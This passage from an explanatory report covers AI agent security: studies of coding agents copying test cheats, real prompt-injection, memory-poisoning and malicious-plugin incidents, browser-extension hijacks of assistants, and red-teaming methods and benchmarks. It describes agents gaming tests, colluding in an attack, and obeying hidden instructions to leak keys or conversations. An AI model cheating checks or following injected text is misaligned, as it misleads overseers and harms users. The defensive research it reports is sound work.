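To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each contained one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents, and every agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but it reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Cheating spread somewhat further when links were random than when neighbours were also connected to one another (34% against 26%), but the experiment was too small to confirm this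 difference.

The comparison between 44% and 2% doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating, since Vaid did not randomly assign which agents had a cheating neighbour. The smaller experiments, which controlled what each agent saw, provide better evidence of cause. The effect in the networks was also short-lived, as all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

Detecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Agents can still learn a working method from a rejected cheat. After an honest agent's warning, 20% of agents cheated if the system had not yet labelled the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted that cheat.

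All the agents in the networks ran on GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. But in the study by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats in 52% to 85% of its submissions when a teammate gave it examples from the agent that spread them best. GPT-5.5 copied cheats in less than 1% of its submissions, although its rate rose when it could revise failed code.

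Hu and colleagues also worked out when cheating should grow as agents build on one another's code. If cheats are still rare, each round multiplies their share of the passing submissions by about

R = kθ / u

where k is the number of earlier submissions an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats successfully when one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes the tests when none of them is. Cheating grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below. Suppose an agent sees five examples and has a 10% chance of copying a single cheat. If it can solve 80% of problems honestly, R is about 0.6 and the cheating dies out. If it can solve only 30%, R is about 1.7 and the cheating spreads. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so difficult work is more at risk.

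An orchestrator that doesn't cheat can still make the problem worse by giving more work to an agent that does. When Hu and colleagues let orchestrators choose among four programming agents based partly on their past test results, several chose the cheating agent more often than an honest version of the same agent. If the agents share their work, this also exposes the others to more cheats. A separate reviewing agent kept some cheats out of the final product but also rejected some genuine solutions.

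Vaid recommends that a system mark work as accepted only after it passes tests the agents cannot see. Both studies covered only programming, but the invoice company could face a similar problem if it judged its agents by how many invoices they cleared. An agent that marked accounts as verified without checking them would look efficient, and others that read its records might start doing the same.

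## What has happened in deployed systems?

Most of the experiments described so far ran in test systems, where researchers chose the task, the victim and the attack. Public cases involve products that people use, but the strength of the evidence varies. In some, criminals or companies tried an attack on real users. In others, researchers made an attack work on a live product, usually against their own accounts. Many more are reported flaws with no sign that anyone had exploited them.

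### Malicious plugins for OpenClaw

The clearest case of criminals targeting an agent's users involves OpenClaw, which people install on their own computers and connect to their email, files and messaging apps. It became very popular in late January 2026, and nobody moderated uploads to its plugin marketplace, ClawHub. Kaspersky's *Don't get pinched* reports that more than 230 malicious plugins appeared on ClawHub and the code-sharing site GitHub between 27 January and 1 February, and that users downloaded them thousands of times.

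The attackers disguised the plugins as trading bots, financial assistants and similar tools. In the documentation, they instructed users to install an extra program, which was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and cloud credentials. Users assumed that a well-documented plugin in the official marketplace was genuine. The attack deceived the users, not the model, so even complete resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented it. Kaspersky lists what the malware could steal but doesn't say how many people lost anything.

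Counts of malicious plugins vary by source and method. According to Intelligibberish's *341 Malicious Skills Found on ClawHub* (2026), the security company Koi found 341 malicious plugins among 2,857 (12%), and one attacker had published 335 of them. Security Affairs' *MoltBot Skills exploited to distribute 400+ malware packages in days* cites a count of 414, in two batches. *ClawdPwned*, an audit based on OWASP's list of risks for language-model software, identified only 49 of 2,556 plugins (2%) as likely malicious.

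Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures gives a figure of 336 malicious plugins, which may be a mistake. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* gives the same number for plugins with access to Google Workspace, out of 1,937 that the company analysed, and Microsoft's figure may have come from there.

Security Affairs reports that the maintainer of the ClawHub marketplace admitted the registry could not be secured, and that most of the malicious plugins stayed online after researchers reported them. In May 2026, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found an account publishing new plugins that carried malware from the same campaign.

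### Companies that planted recommendations

Ordinary businesses have also tried to poison assistants' memories. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant a recommendation. The companies worked in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one was a security vendor.

The companies hid the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request asked for a summary, but it also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. This broke the assumption that text in the user's prompt box expresses what the user wants. Little about such a request marks it as suspicious, because the memory feature exists to save what users ask it to save. In laboratory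 tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, models nearly always saved what they were asked to.

These attempts targeted real users, but Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the buttons, how many assistants saved the text or whether anyone received worse advice as a result. Its example of a finance chief who signs a bad contract is hypothetical. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

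Microsoft's defences for its assistant, Copilot, include filtering prompts, separating outside content from the user's instructions, and letting users view and delete saved memories. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported. Companies can also search their email for links that open an assistant with a request to remember something.

The report changed the evidence on memory poisoning. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had released its review of OpenClaw a day earlier. MITRE graded plugin compromise as "realized", meaning that attackers had used it, but memory poisoning only as "demonstrated".

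### OpenClaw installations open to the internet

Some OpenClaw users accidentally exposed their agents to strangers. OpenClaw treated any connection from the same computer as safe and gave it full access without a password. But many installations ran behind a proxy, a program that forwards internet traffic, and a badly configured proxy made outside requests look local.

According to Kaspersky, the researcher Jamieson O'Reilly used such openings to reach passwords for other services, Slack accounts and months of private conversations. O'Reilly could also send messages as the owner and run commands with full control of the computer. The fix is to require a login and keep the control panel off the public internet. Kaspersky also recommends running OpenClaw on a spare computer, isolated from the rest of the network.

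It is less clear how often criminals did the same thing. A machine-written summary in the OECD's AI incident monitor, *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026), says that researchers confirmed active exploitation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, which covers a scan by the company SecurityScorecard, says only that exploitation "appears likely". Techzine reports that the scan linked 549 exposed installations to earlier data breaches, but this doesn't show that the attackers got in through OpenClaw.

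The number of exposed installations is also uncertain. A scan in late January found nearly 1,000 without a login, and OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Exposes Widespread Security Vulnerabilities and Data Leaks* (2026) reports more than 1,800 that leaked data. The scanning company Censys had counted over 21,000 by 31 January, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw’s Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*. By August, *ASTELD* (2026) cited more than 500,000. These figures measure different things, since an installation can be reachable from the internet and still require a password. *ASTELD* puts the number that attackers could take over by known methods at just over 15,000.

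### Demonstrations with documents, web pages and email

Researchers have shown on live products that a single piece of hostile content can cause lasting harm. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger asked Google's Gemini to summarise a document containing hidden text. Gemini treated the user's next routine reply as permission and saved false personal details to its long-term memory. Google considered the likelihood and impact low, partly because the attacker had to get the user to open the document. Gemini also displayed a notice when it saved a memory, so an attentive user could delete the entry.

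The harm was greater in an October 2025 demonstration on Amazon Bedrock, a service for building agents. For Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, Lu and Chen built a travel assistant that could read websites and had memory switched on. When a user gave it a link to a hostile page, it answered normally, but hidden text from the page got into the summary that Bedrock saved to memory at the end of the session. In later sessions, Bedrock placed this summary among the agent's standing instructions, treating it as being as trustworthy as the developer's own, and the assistant secretly sent the user's conversations to the attacker.

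Unit 42 does not consider this a vulnerability in Bedrock itself. Amazon replied that developers can easily reduce the risk by turning on Bedrock's guardrails, which include a filter for prompt attacks. Lu and Chen left the guardrails off, so they showed what can happen to an unprotected agent but did not test Amazon's claim.

OpenClaw agents proved vulnerable to ordinary email in two tests, acting as confused deputies in both. Kaspersky describes one in which Matvey Kukuy, the head of Archestra.AI, sent a hostile message to a mailbox connected to OpenClaw and then asked the agent to check the mail. The agent handed over a private key from the computer. In the other test, a user's agent forwarded emails to a simulated attacker without asking for confirmation.

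MITRE describes a persistent injection attack that researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated against OpenClaw. A hostile web page caused OpenClaw to run a program that added instructions to OpenClaw's future prompts. The attacker could then keep sending it new commands. MITRE's suggested defences include restricting which tools an agent can use on untrusted data and separating the agent's components from one another.

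### Browser extensions that command an assistant

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read web pages and act on sites where the user is logged in. In April 2026, the security company LayerX found that the extension accepted commands from any program running on Claude's website, including one inserted by another browser extension, because it treated everything on that site as coming from Anthropic. LayerX showed that a hostile extension with no special permissions could use Claude to act in the user's Gmail, Google Drive and GitHub accounts. In May, Anthropic limited outside requests to nine fixed tasks.

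Another company, Manifold Security, then found that a hostile extension could still start those tasks by imitating a user's click. Three of the tasks read the user's email, latest document or calendar. According to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, the user still had to approve the task under the default settings. If the user had allowed Claude to act without asking, the task ran silently. The result was the same with three Claude models because the flaw was in Claude's extension.

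Manifold reported the problem on 21 May along with a second flaw. Anthropic acknowledged both reports the next day and then closed them. It said that LayerX's earlier report already covered the false clicks and "remains open pending a complete fix." Manifold found the relevant code unchanged in the version released on 7 July, eight versions later. The Hacker News examined that version and confirmed the finding. By 14 July, Anthropic had not published a security notice or a public response. Manifold says that adding one line of code to reject imitation clicks would stop the attack.

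The second flaw was that the extension could start in a mode that skipped all permission checks if the address of its side panel contained a particular setting. Only the extension could create such an address, so an attacker could not use the flaw directly, and Anthropic classified the report as informational. Manifold worried that a future bug would let an attacker create one too, and recommended that the panel always start in the mode that asks for approval.

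In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counts Manifold's work among four studies published within about ten days in July. The other three, also by researchers rather than criminals, covered memories planted by email, a cheap way to put a backdoor into a model, and connectors to outside tools that change over time.

GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026) reports that Anthropic made the extension generally available to paying customers in late August. An image with the article shows Claude sorting open invoices across several browser tabs, much like the invoice company's agents. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks*, argues that companies confuse bugs a vendor can fix with the authority an agent has while it works, which remains after any patch.

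In September, researchers demonstrated BragJack, an attack in which a single malicious extension could take over AI features in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome (Ofonagoro, 2026, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents*). Some of the demonstrations reached files, sensors or browser data, according to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026).

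In November, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* described a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to the Claude agent on a desktop computer. A browser extension that could control Claude's website could use Dispatch to run code on that computer, or on a different one signed in to the same account. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) adds that the extension could also approve the agent's permission requests, so these requests offered no protection. Dispatch treated any command from the user's account as coming from the user. Anthropic is retiring the feature, but Weizman says other Claude products have the same design.

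All these attacks require the victim to install a malicious extension first. This makes them harder to carry out, but the criminals on ClawHub had little trouble getting people to install plugins.

### Flaws with no known use

Most of OpenClaw's security record consists of reported flaws, not attacks. Kaspersky reports that an audit in late January found 512 vulnerabilities, eight of them critical. Researchers then filed 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026). *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) reports that the total had reached 602 a month later.

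*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* attributes the rise in reports partly to a better disclosure process and a growing number of researchers, so this does not mean that OpenClaw was becoming less secure. OpenClaw can take orders through messaging apps, and the paper traces many of the flaws to access rules that relied on details of the sender's identity that could change on those apps. Anyone who could copy a trusted sender's details might therefore be able to command the agent.

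One of the most serious flaws let an attacker take over a computer if its owner clicked a malicious link. OpenClaw accepted a connection address from the link and connected to it without asking. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) says that the flaw affected versions before 2026.1.29, so updating fixed it. Techzine reports that exploit code was public, so the lack of a confirmed attack is less reassuring.

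In April 2026, Unit 42 examined a starter kit for Amazon's AgentCore, a platform for running agents. SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock 'Agent God Mode'* explains that the kit's default permissions covered the whole account, so any agent could read and alter every other agent's memory. Amazon replied that those permissions "should never be used in a production system", but a company that kept them would have let one compromised agent poison all the others. The fix is to give each agent access only to its own resources.

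### Attacks between agents

Neither these cases nor MITRE's four OpenClaw investigations include a confirmed attack in which an outsider compromised one agent and used it to compromise another. The AgentCore permissions would have made such an attack possible, but Unit 42 reported a weakness, not an incident. The closest real event was in July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents helped one another cheat and hundreds joined an attack on Hugging Face, but that conduct began with the agents, not an outside attacker.

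These attacks could happen without being recognised. If a forged email led to a fraudulent payment at the invoice company, the bank would see an authorised transfer and the payment agent's log would show a normal request from the orchestrator. The company might then record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud without tracing it through the other agents.

### What case counts cannot show

The number of public cases depends on how many attacks people notice and report, as well as on how many occur. If N is the number of attacks, d the share that victims recognise and r the share of those that become public, the number of public cases is

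C = N × d × r

The public record can't be converted into an attack rate because nobody has measured what share of attacks on agents victims recognise, or what share of those they disclose. If victims recognised one attack in five and disclosed one in four of those, ten public cases would represent 200 attacks. If victims began to recognise two in five, the number of public cases would double with no increase in attacks.

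There are reasons to think d is low. Microsoft warns that people may not realise their assistant's memory has changed, or know how to check it. The delay before a planted memory takes effect also makes the cause harder to trace. TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports a similar problem with browser assistants, whose network traffic can look normal while they carry out an attacker's task.

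Companies also have little reason to publicise an attack that embarrasses them, unless the law requires it. OpenClaw's flaws are unusually visible because its code and many of its security reports are public. A closed product with fewer known flaws may be safer, or its maker may disclose less.

Security companies have the opposite incentive. Unit 42's article on Bedrock recommends several Palo Alto Networks products, and Weizman's employer sells protection against the kind of risk that Weizman found. This incentive affects which flaws researchers look for and how alarming the headlines are, but it doesn't make the findings false. The Hacker News was able to check Manifold's claims for itself.

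Summaries can also misreport numbers. Microsoft found about 50 prompts from 31 companies, but OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026) gives the figure as "over 50 companies". Anyone counting incidents from such summaries would repeat the error.

User reports also need careful interpretation. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts about OpenClaw and found 162 that described a concrete security concern. They also reviewed 358 issues the project had labelled as security-related, but only 180 described a specific problem. Even these describe only possible weaknesses, because the researchers did not check whether an attacker could exploit them.

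## How do red teams test agent systems, and what do they find?

The public record doesn't include an attack rate, so the invoice company can't use it to estimate its risk. It can learn more by having a red team attack a copy of its four-agent system and record how far each attempt gets.

### Planning a test of the invoice company

The testers start by listing each agent's tools, permissions and memories, and the other agents it can message. Here they can find a weak point from the list alone. The records agent can change the supplier database, and some of its notes come from emails, so a stranger's text could still reach the bank.

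The testers then decide what the attacker controls, which might be just an email address or might be the scanning tool itself. They also agree with the company on what is off limits, such as contacting real suppliers.

The company next decides which harms matter. It might choose a payment to the wrong account, a false supplier record, a leak of confidential prices and a backlog of unpaid bills. It needs a separate result for each harm, because an average can hide the result for the most serious one. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives an example in which attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five harms. Attempts to steal a user's files and demand a ransom succeeded less often than that, but would do far more damage than sending a harmless email, which also counted towards the average.

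Each test should follow a whole task, for example from the arrival of an email to a payment, with a later session if memory is involved. Results for a single model can be misleading. In a simulated market, Microsoft found Claude Sonnet 4.5 nearly immune to injections that worked on smaller models. But Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports that even GPT-5 struggled in networks of agents, where a single malicious message could spread.

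### Recording where each attack stopped

Suppose the testers run the forged bank-change email 50 times. The results below are invented.

| Stage | Runs that got this far | What stopped the others |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent passes on the false account number | 40 | Mail agent reported the email as suspicious |
| Records agent saves the number | 24 | Records agent left it out of its notes |
| Records agent retrieves it in a later session | 18 | The memory search returned other entries |
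| Orchestrator requests the payment | 15 | Orchestrator noticed a conflict with an older invoice |
| Bank receives the payment | 3 | Payment software rejected the account |

The attack success rate is 6%, but the payment software stopped 12 of the 15 requests that reached it. If it had let them through, the rate would have been 30%. The testers might find in the logs that in the other three runs the records agent had also changed the supplier database. The company would then know to require an independent check on changes to bank details, and the testers could repeat the same runs to see whether that check works.

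Even if the repeat test produced no fraudulent payments, the risk might not be zero. If an attack succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an approximate upper limit of

p ≈ 3 / n

After 50 runs without a success, the upper limit on the attack success rate is about 6%, the same as the original success rate. The testers would need about 300 runs without a success to lower the limit to 1%, and it would apply only to the attacks they tried.

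### Deciding what to cover

Two published checklists can help testers avoid missing a type of attack. The *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, calls for continuous testing of complete workflows and the connections between agents. The full text (Huang, 2025) is for experienced security testers and leaves threat modelling and repairs to other documents, so the invoice company would still have to decide which attackers to consider and how to fix what the testers find.

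The guide has 12 categories. Seven cover ways to influence an agent, through its controls, goals, hallucinations, knowledge base, memory, suppliers or fellow agents. Three more cover the damage that follows, which can be harm to physical systems, the spread of a compromise or the exhaustion of computing resources. The last two cover oversight, specifically what happens when the person or program checking an agent is unavailable, and whether investigators can trace what the agent did. To check traceability, the testers could give the invoice company's staff the logs from a successful attack and see whether the staff can find the original email.

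An unofficial summary, *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide (CSA)*, divides red teaming into preparation, execution, analysis and reporting. Its suggested measures include the share of attacks that succeed, how long the company takes to detect and contain an attack, and how many harmful actions go unnoticed.

The other checklist is Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures, which *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) announced in April. Microsoft drew on red-team tests of its own agents, reviews by teams across the company and interviews with outside developers. The taxonomy separates security failures, which damage a system's confidentiality, availability or integrity, from safety failures, which harm users or society, for instance by giving some users worse service than others. It also distinguishes failures unique to agents from older problems that agents make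 worse.

The first version was mostly a forecast. Microsoft revised it in June 2026 and added seven categories, after 12 months of red-team engagements against deployed systems had confirmed some of its predictions and contradicted others.

| Added category | What happens | Example at the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component brings hostile instructions into the system | The scanner's description changes how an agent pays bills |
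| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's goal | An agent told to clear a backlog starts skipping checks |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or permission | The orchestrator accepts a false claim of the finance director's approval |
| Visual attack | Content on a screen misleads an agent that uses a graphical interface | An agent on the bank's website obeys text too small for people to read |
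| Session context contamination | Data introduced early in a session biases later steps | An early email makes a later change of account seem expected |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A server exploits the way agents connect to tools | One server's text overrides the company's own payment tool |
| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, instructions or approval rules | The mail agent tells a stranger which payments need approval |

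The categories overlap. A poisoned description of the invoice scanner, for example, is both a supply chain compromise and plugin abuse. Two teams could file the same attack under different headings, so the list is more useful for checking a test plan for gaps than for counting failures.

### What Microsoft's testers found

The testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other control. Outside content was the most reliable way into a system, and the testers often combined it with memory poisoning, so that one successful injection affected later sessions.

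Attacks that built up over a long session also worked well. They were hard to detect because no single step looked abnormal, and most of the systems had no way to monitor behaviour across a session. Many of the most damaging attacks required the attacker to first learn about the system's design or capabilities, which agents often revealed when asked. In an agent, such a leak can show an attacker which tools and safeguards to target, though companies may consider it a minor embarrassment in a chatbot.

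Microsoft reports these frequencies in words such as "high" and "very high", without saying how many systems the team tested or how often each attack failed. Red teams also choose which attacks to try, so a frequent finding may partly reflect where the testers spent their time. The results are good evidence that these weaknesses exist in deployed systems, but they don't provide an attack success rate for the invoice company.

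### What a tool that scores replies can't see

PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming toolkit, automates part of the testing by sending hostile prompts to a model, scoring the replies and logging the results. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026), a joint project with OWASP, assessed how well PyRIT supports the kinds of test in the 2025 guide.

According to the evaluation's estimates, PyRIT covers at least 95% of core red-teaming work, such as running prompts and scoring replies, and 80% of tests of how an agent responds to hostile prompts. The estimate falls to 40% for checking what the whole system does. These figures describe how much of the work the tool supports, not the share of weaknesses it would find.

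PyRIT can't observe tool calls or an agent's internal state, and it tests only one target at a time, so it can't test coordination between agents. If the records agent replied that it could not change a bank account without confirmation, PyRIT could score this as a refusal even if the agent had already changed the database. Cartagena and Teixeira found this kind of mismatch between reply and action. An agent might also claim to have made a payment that it never requested. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) therefore recommends recording an agent's tool calls and comparing them with its replies.

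The tool still needs expert testers to set the objectives, write or collect the test prompts, choose a model to score the replies and investigate the results. The Cloud Security Alliance found no official library of attack patterns and warns that the number of options may overwhelm beginners.

### How AgentDojo works

AgentDojo measures actions more directly. It simulates an office workspace, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Each test pairs an ordinary task with a harmful one that the attacker wants the agent to perform. For example, the agent might have to look up a calendar event that contains the attacker's instruction to send an email. The original paper, *AgentDojo* (2024), introduced 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests.

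*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) explains that a conventional program decides whether an attack has succeeded by inspecting the simulated environment afterwards. The program can check whether an email was sent or money moved, so the result doesn't depend on what the agent says or on a language model's judgement. AgentDojo also gives the agent each harmful task as an ordinary request, to confirm that the agent can do it. Otherwise an agent that can't send money would appear to resist every attempt at theft.

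These checks are reliable but limited. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) criticises the main benchmarks for judging success too coarsely and for using tasks in which the agent rarely has to choose its next step based on what it has just read. A pass or fail result also doesn't show how close an attack came to succeeding. In the invented test of the invoice company, the results would show 47 failed attacks but not that 12 of them reached the payment software.

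### Why a low score can mislead

A fixed benchmark uses the same attacks every time, which makes it easy to compare two versions of a system, but developers can train their models on those attacks or similar ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) notes that frontier models have saturated several fixed benchmarks since autumn 2025, while human testers still succeed in attacking those models. *AutoPI* (2026) argues that scores on such a benchmark increasingly reflect how outdated its attack templates are.

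CAISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on AgentDojo. The strongest of the benchmark's existing attacks succeeded 11% of the time, but new attacks from a joint exercise with the UK AI Security Institute succeeded 81% of the time. The testers developed the new attacks on one set of workspace tasks and measured them on another, so the increase wasn't just a result of tailoring attacks to particular tasks. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings.

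Even a benchmark of real attacks can only show how an agent copes with what is already on the web, not with someone who deliberately tries to break it. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 38,675 injections, most of which a browser agent had encountered on live websites. Replayed unchanged, the injections succeeded on only a few percent of tasks. When an automated attacker adapted them to each agent, the average success rate rose to 79%.

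A low attack success rate may also be due more to the model than to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, so every defence looked nearly perfect on that model. On the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the filter PIGuard stopped the standard attack completely, but adaptive attacks succeeded 28% of the time.

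An attack's success also depends on where the hostile text enters. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, put identical text either in a tool's results or in its description. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time through results and 74.6% through descriptions, while for GPT-4.1 the figures were 54.9% and 6.8%. Across 13 models, 44.9% of pairs switched order between the two rankings. Unrelated rankings would disagree on about half, so a model's rank in one test barely predicted its rank in the other. Still, for most models, testing only tool results would not have hidden a large weakness, as it underestimated the higher of a model's two rates by a median of 1.4 percentage points.

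Most benchmarks also give the attacker only one try. When CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. It stayed well below 100% because, as in Gray Swan's competition, some targets were much harder than others. This is another reason to report each harm separately.

An attack's success can also depend on how much the user leaves to the agent. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how precisely the user had specified them. Without a defence, the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the choice of action to outside content, such as a to-do list on a web page, and in at most 63.9% of cases where the request was more specific. The invoice company should therefore test requests as its employees word them, because "deal with this morning's email" may be much riskier than "pay invoice 418".

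### Testing whether the agent still works

A test needs to measure how often attacks succeed and how many ordinary tasks the agent completes with and without an attack. The attack success rate isn't enough on its own, because an agent that ignored every email would never pay a forged invoice but would also leave genuine ones unpaid.

Ma and colleagues found that the defences that looked strongest often interfered most with ordinary tasks. Two filters, PIGuard and ProtectAI, reduced task completion by a quarter to a half on every model, partly because they removed text the agent needed. DRIFT, which restricts the agent to a plan based on the user's request, lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's completion rate from 70.2% to 45.6%. The same drop at the invoice company would send about 490 of its 2,000 monthly invoices back to employees.

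Ma and colleagues rated CaMeL the most effective defence overall, but it reduced performance on ordinary work the most on four of the five models. Its developers had reported a drop of only seven percentage points. Another system, Progent, limits which tool calls an agent can make, and it reduced performance by at most seven points. The company would have to test each defence on its own invoices to find out which results apply to its work.

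Filters need a similar test on harmless content. Chen and colleagues paired each attacked web page with an otherwise identical copy without the injection, so a detector couldn't do well by recognising the kind of page. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model at this task, still flagged about 14% to 15% of the clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4% to 5% but had lower overall scores. Some models also identified an injection when asked to look for one, then followed the same injection while doing a task, so a good detection score isn't enough to show that an agent is safe.

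### Experts, competitions, benchmarks and automated attackers

| Method | Cost | Coverage | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing | High, since each system takes skilled people's time | Deep on one system, but dependent on the testers' ideas | High if they test the whole system with the access a real attacker would have |
| Public competition | Prizes, hosting and judging | Many people and ideas, in scenarios the organisers choose | Human attackers who adapt, often with more information than a stranger would have |
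| Fixed benchmark | Low, and easy to repeat | Only the tasks and attacks it contains | Low for an attacker who adapts |
| Automated attacker | Computing time and some expert setup | Many attempts, but only with the techniques it uses | Adapts to the target, but often in a simulation with unlimited fresh starts |

People can still find attacks that automated methods miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports that, on a selected set of scenarios and defences, human testers collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for an automated search. The human result combines many people's efforts, so a single expert might not do as well.

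Competitions can collect many attack attempts cheaply. Gray Swan's 2025 event had $40,000 in prizes, or about 15 cents for each attempt Dziemian and colleagues counted, excluding the cost of running it. But participants attacked test scenarios rather than any particular company's system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes such events as most useful for models that already resist known attacks.

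An automated attacker costs less to run repeatedly, but its results depend on the model that generates the attacks. Hofer and colleagues found that stronger models were usually better attackers, although some refused because of their safety training. Their best method succeeded 45.2% of the time against a small open model and about 5% against GPT-5. Attacks developed on small open models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so a company can't save money by running the attacker against a cheaper model than the one it uses.

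A failed automated attack is also weak evidence of safety. In one experiment in *RAISED* (2026), the attacker could not improve because it got no useful feedback from the target, so the paper does not count the failure as evidence that its defence works. *AutoPI* notes that an attacker can adapt very well within a few techniques and still miss a weakness that a different technique would expose.

The invoice company could run a fixed benchmark after every software update to catch old problems that have returned, and use an automated attacker less often to look for new ones. It should bring in experts before launch and whenever it gives an agent a new tool, memory or permission, because such a change can open a route for attack that no earlier test covered.

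## Why do security practice and training lag behind deployment?

By the end of 2025, published guidance covered attacks through tools, through memory and between agents. Existing surveys suggest that few companies have tested their agents against these attacks. Much of the guidance appeared within about a year of the products it concerns, so the longer delay seems to be in applying it.

### Guidance and products compared

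| Date | Products | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | OpenAI starts testing long-term memory in ChatGPT | |
| November 2024 | Anthropic releases MCP | |
| February 2025 | | OWASP starts publishing guidance on agent threats |
| April 2025 | Google launches A2A | Microsoft publishes its first taxonomy of agent failures |
| May 2025 | | The Cloud Security Alliance publishes its red-teaming guide |
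| December 2025 | 20 of 30 leading agents support MCP, and six support A2A | OWASP publishes its list of the top ten agent risks |
| January 2026 | | The US standards agency NIST asks the public how to secure agents |
| May 2026 | | Several national agencies publish joint guidance on agents |
| June 2026 | | Microsoft revises its taxonomy |

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documented 30 widely used agents as of December 2025. Of these, 24 had launched or gained major new agentic features in the previous two years.

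OWASP published its first guidance on agents three months after MCP's release, and its top-ten list 13 months after. The gap was longer for memory, since ChatGPT's memory feature was already a year old when that first guidance came out. Greshake and colleagues had shown in 2023 that an attack could survive in an assistant's memory.

NIST and MITRE started with general guidance on AI. MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, dates from 2021, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework dates from January 2023. MITRE has kept ATLAS up to date, but NIST was still collecting ideas on agents in early 2026. The joint guidance had appeared by late May, according to *Phishing most prevalent cyber attack, confirms UK survey* (2026), an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW.

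### OWASP's list of agent risks

OWASP had already published a top-ten list for language-model applications, so the agentic list gave security teams a familiar format. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced the agentic list in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* and named an example for six of its ten entries.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Example in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goal hijack | Hidden text gives the agent a different goal | EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot |
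| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Amazon Q, a programming assistant |
| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent gains authority it should not have | None |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An outside tool or agent changes the agent's behaviour | GitHub's MCP server |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent runs unsafe code | AutoGPT, an early open-source agent |
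| Memory and context poisoning | False content steers the agent's later behaviour | Google's Gemini |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Someone forges, alters or replays agents' messages | None |
| Cascading failures | One bad output causes harm across several agents | None |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | None |
| Rogue agents | The agent acts against its intended purpose | Replit, a programming platform |

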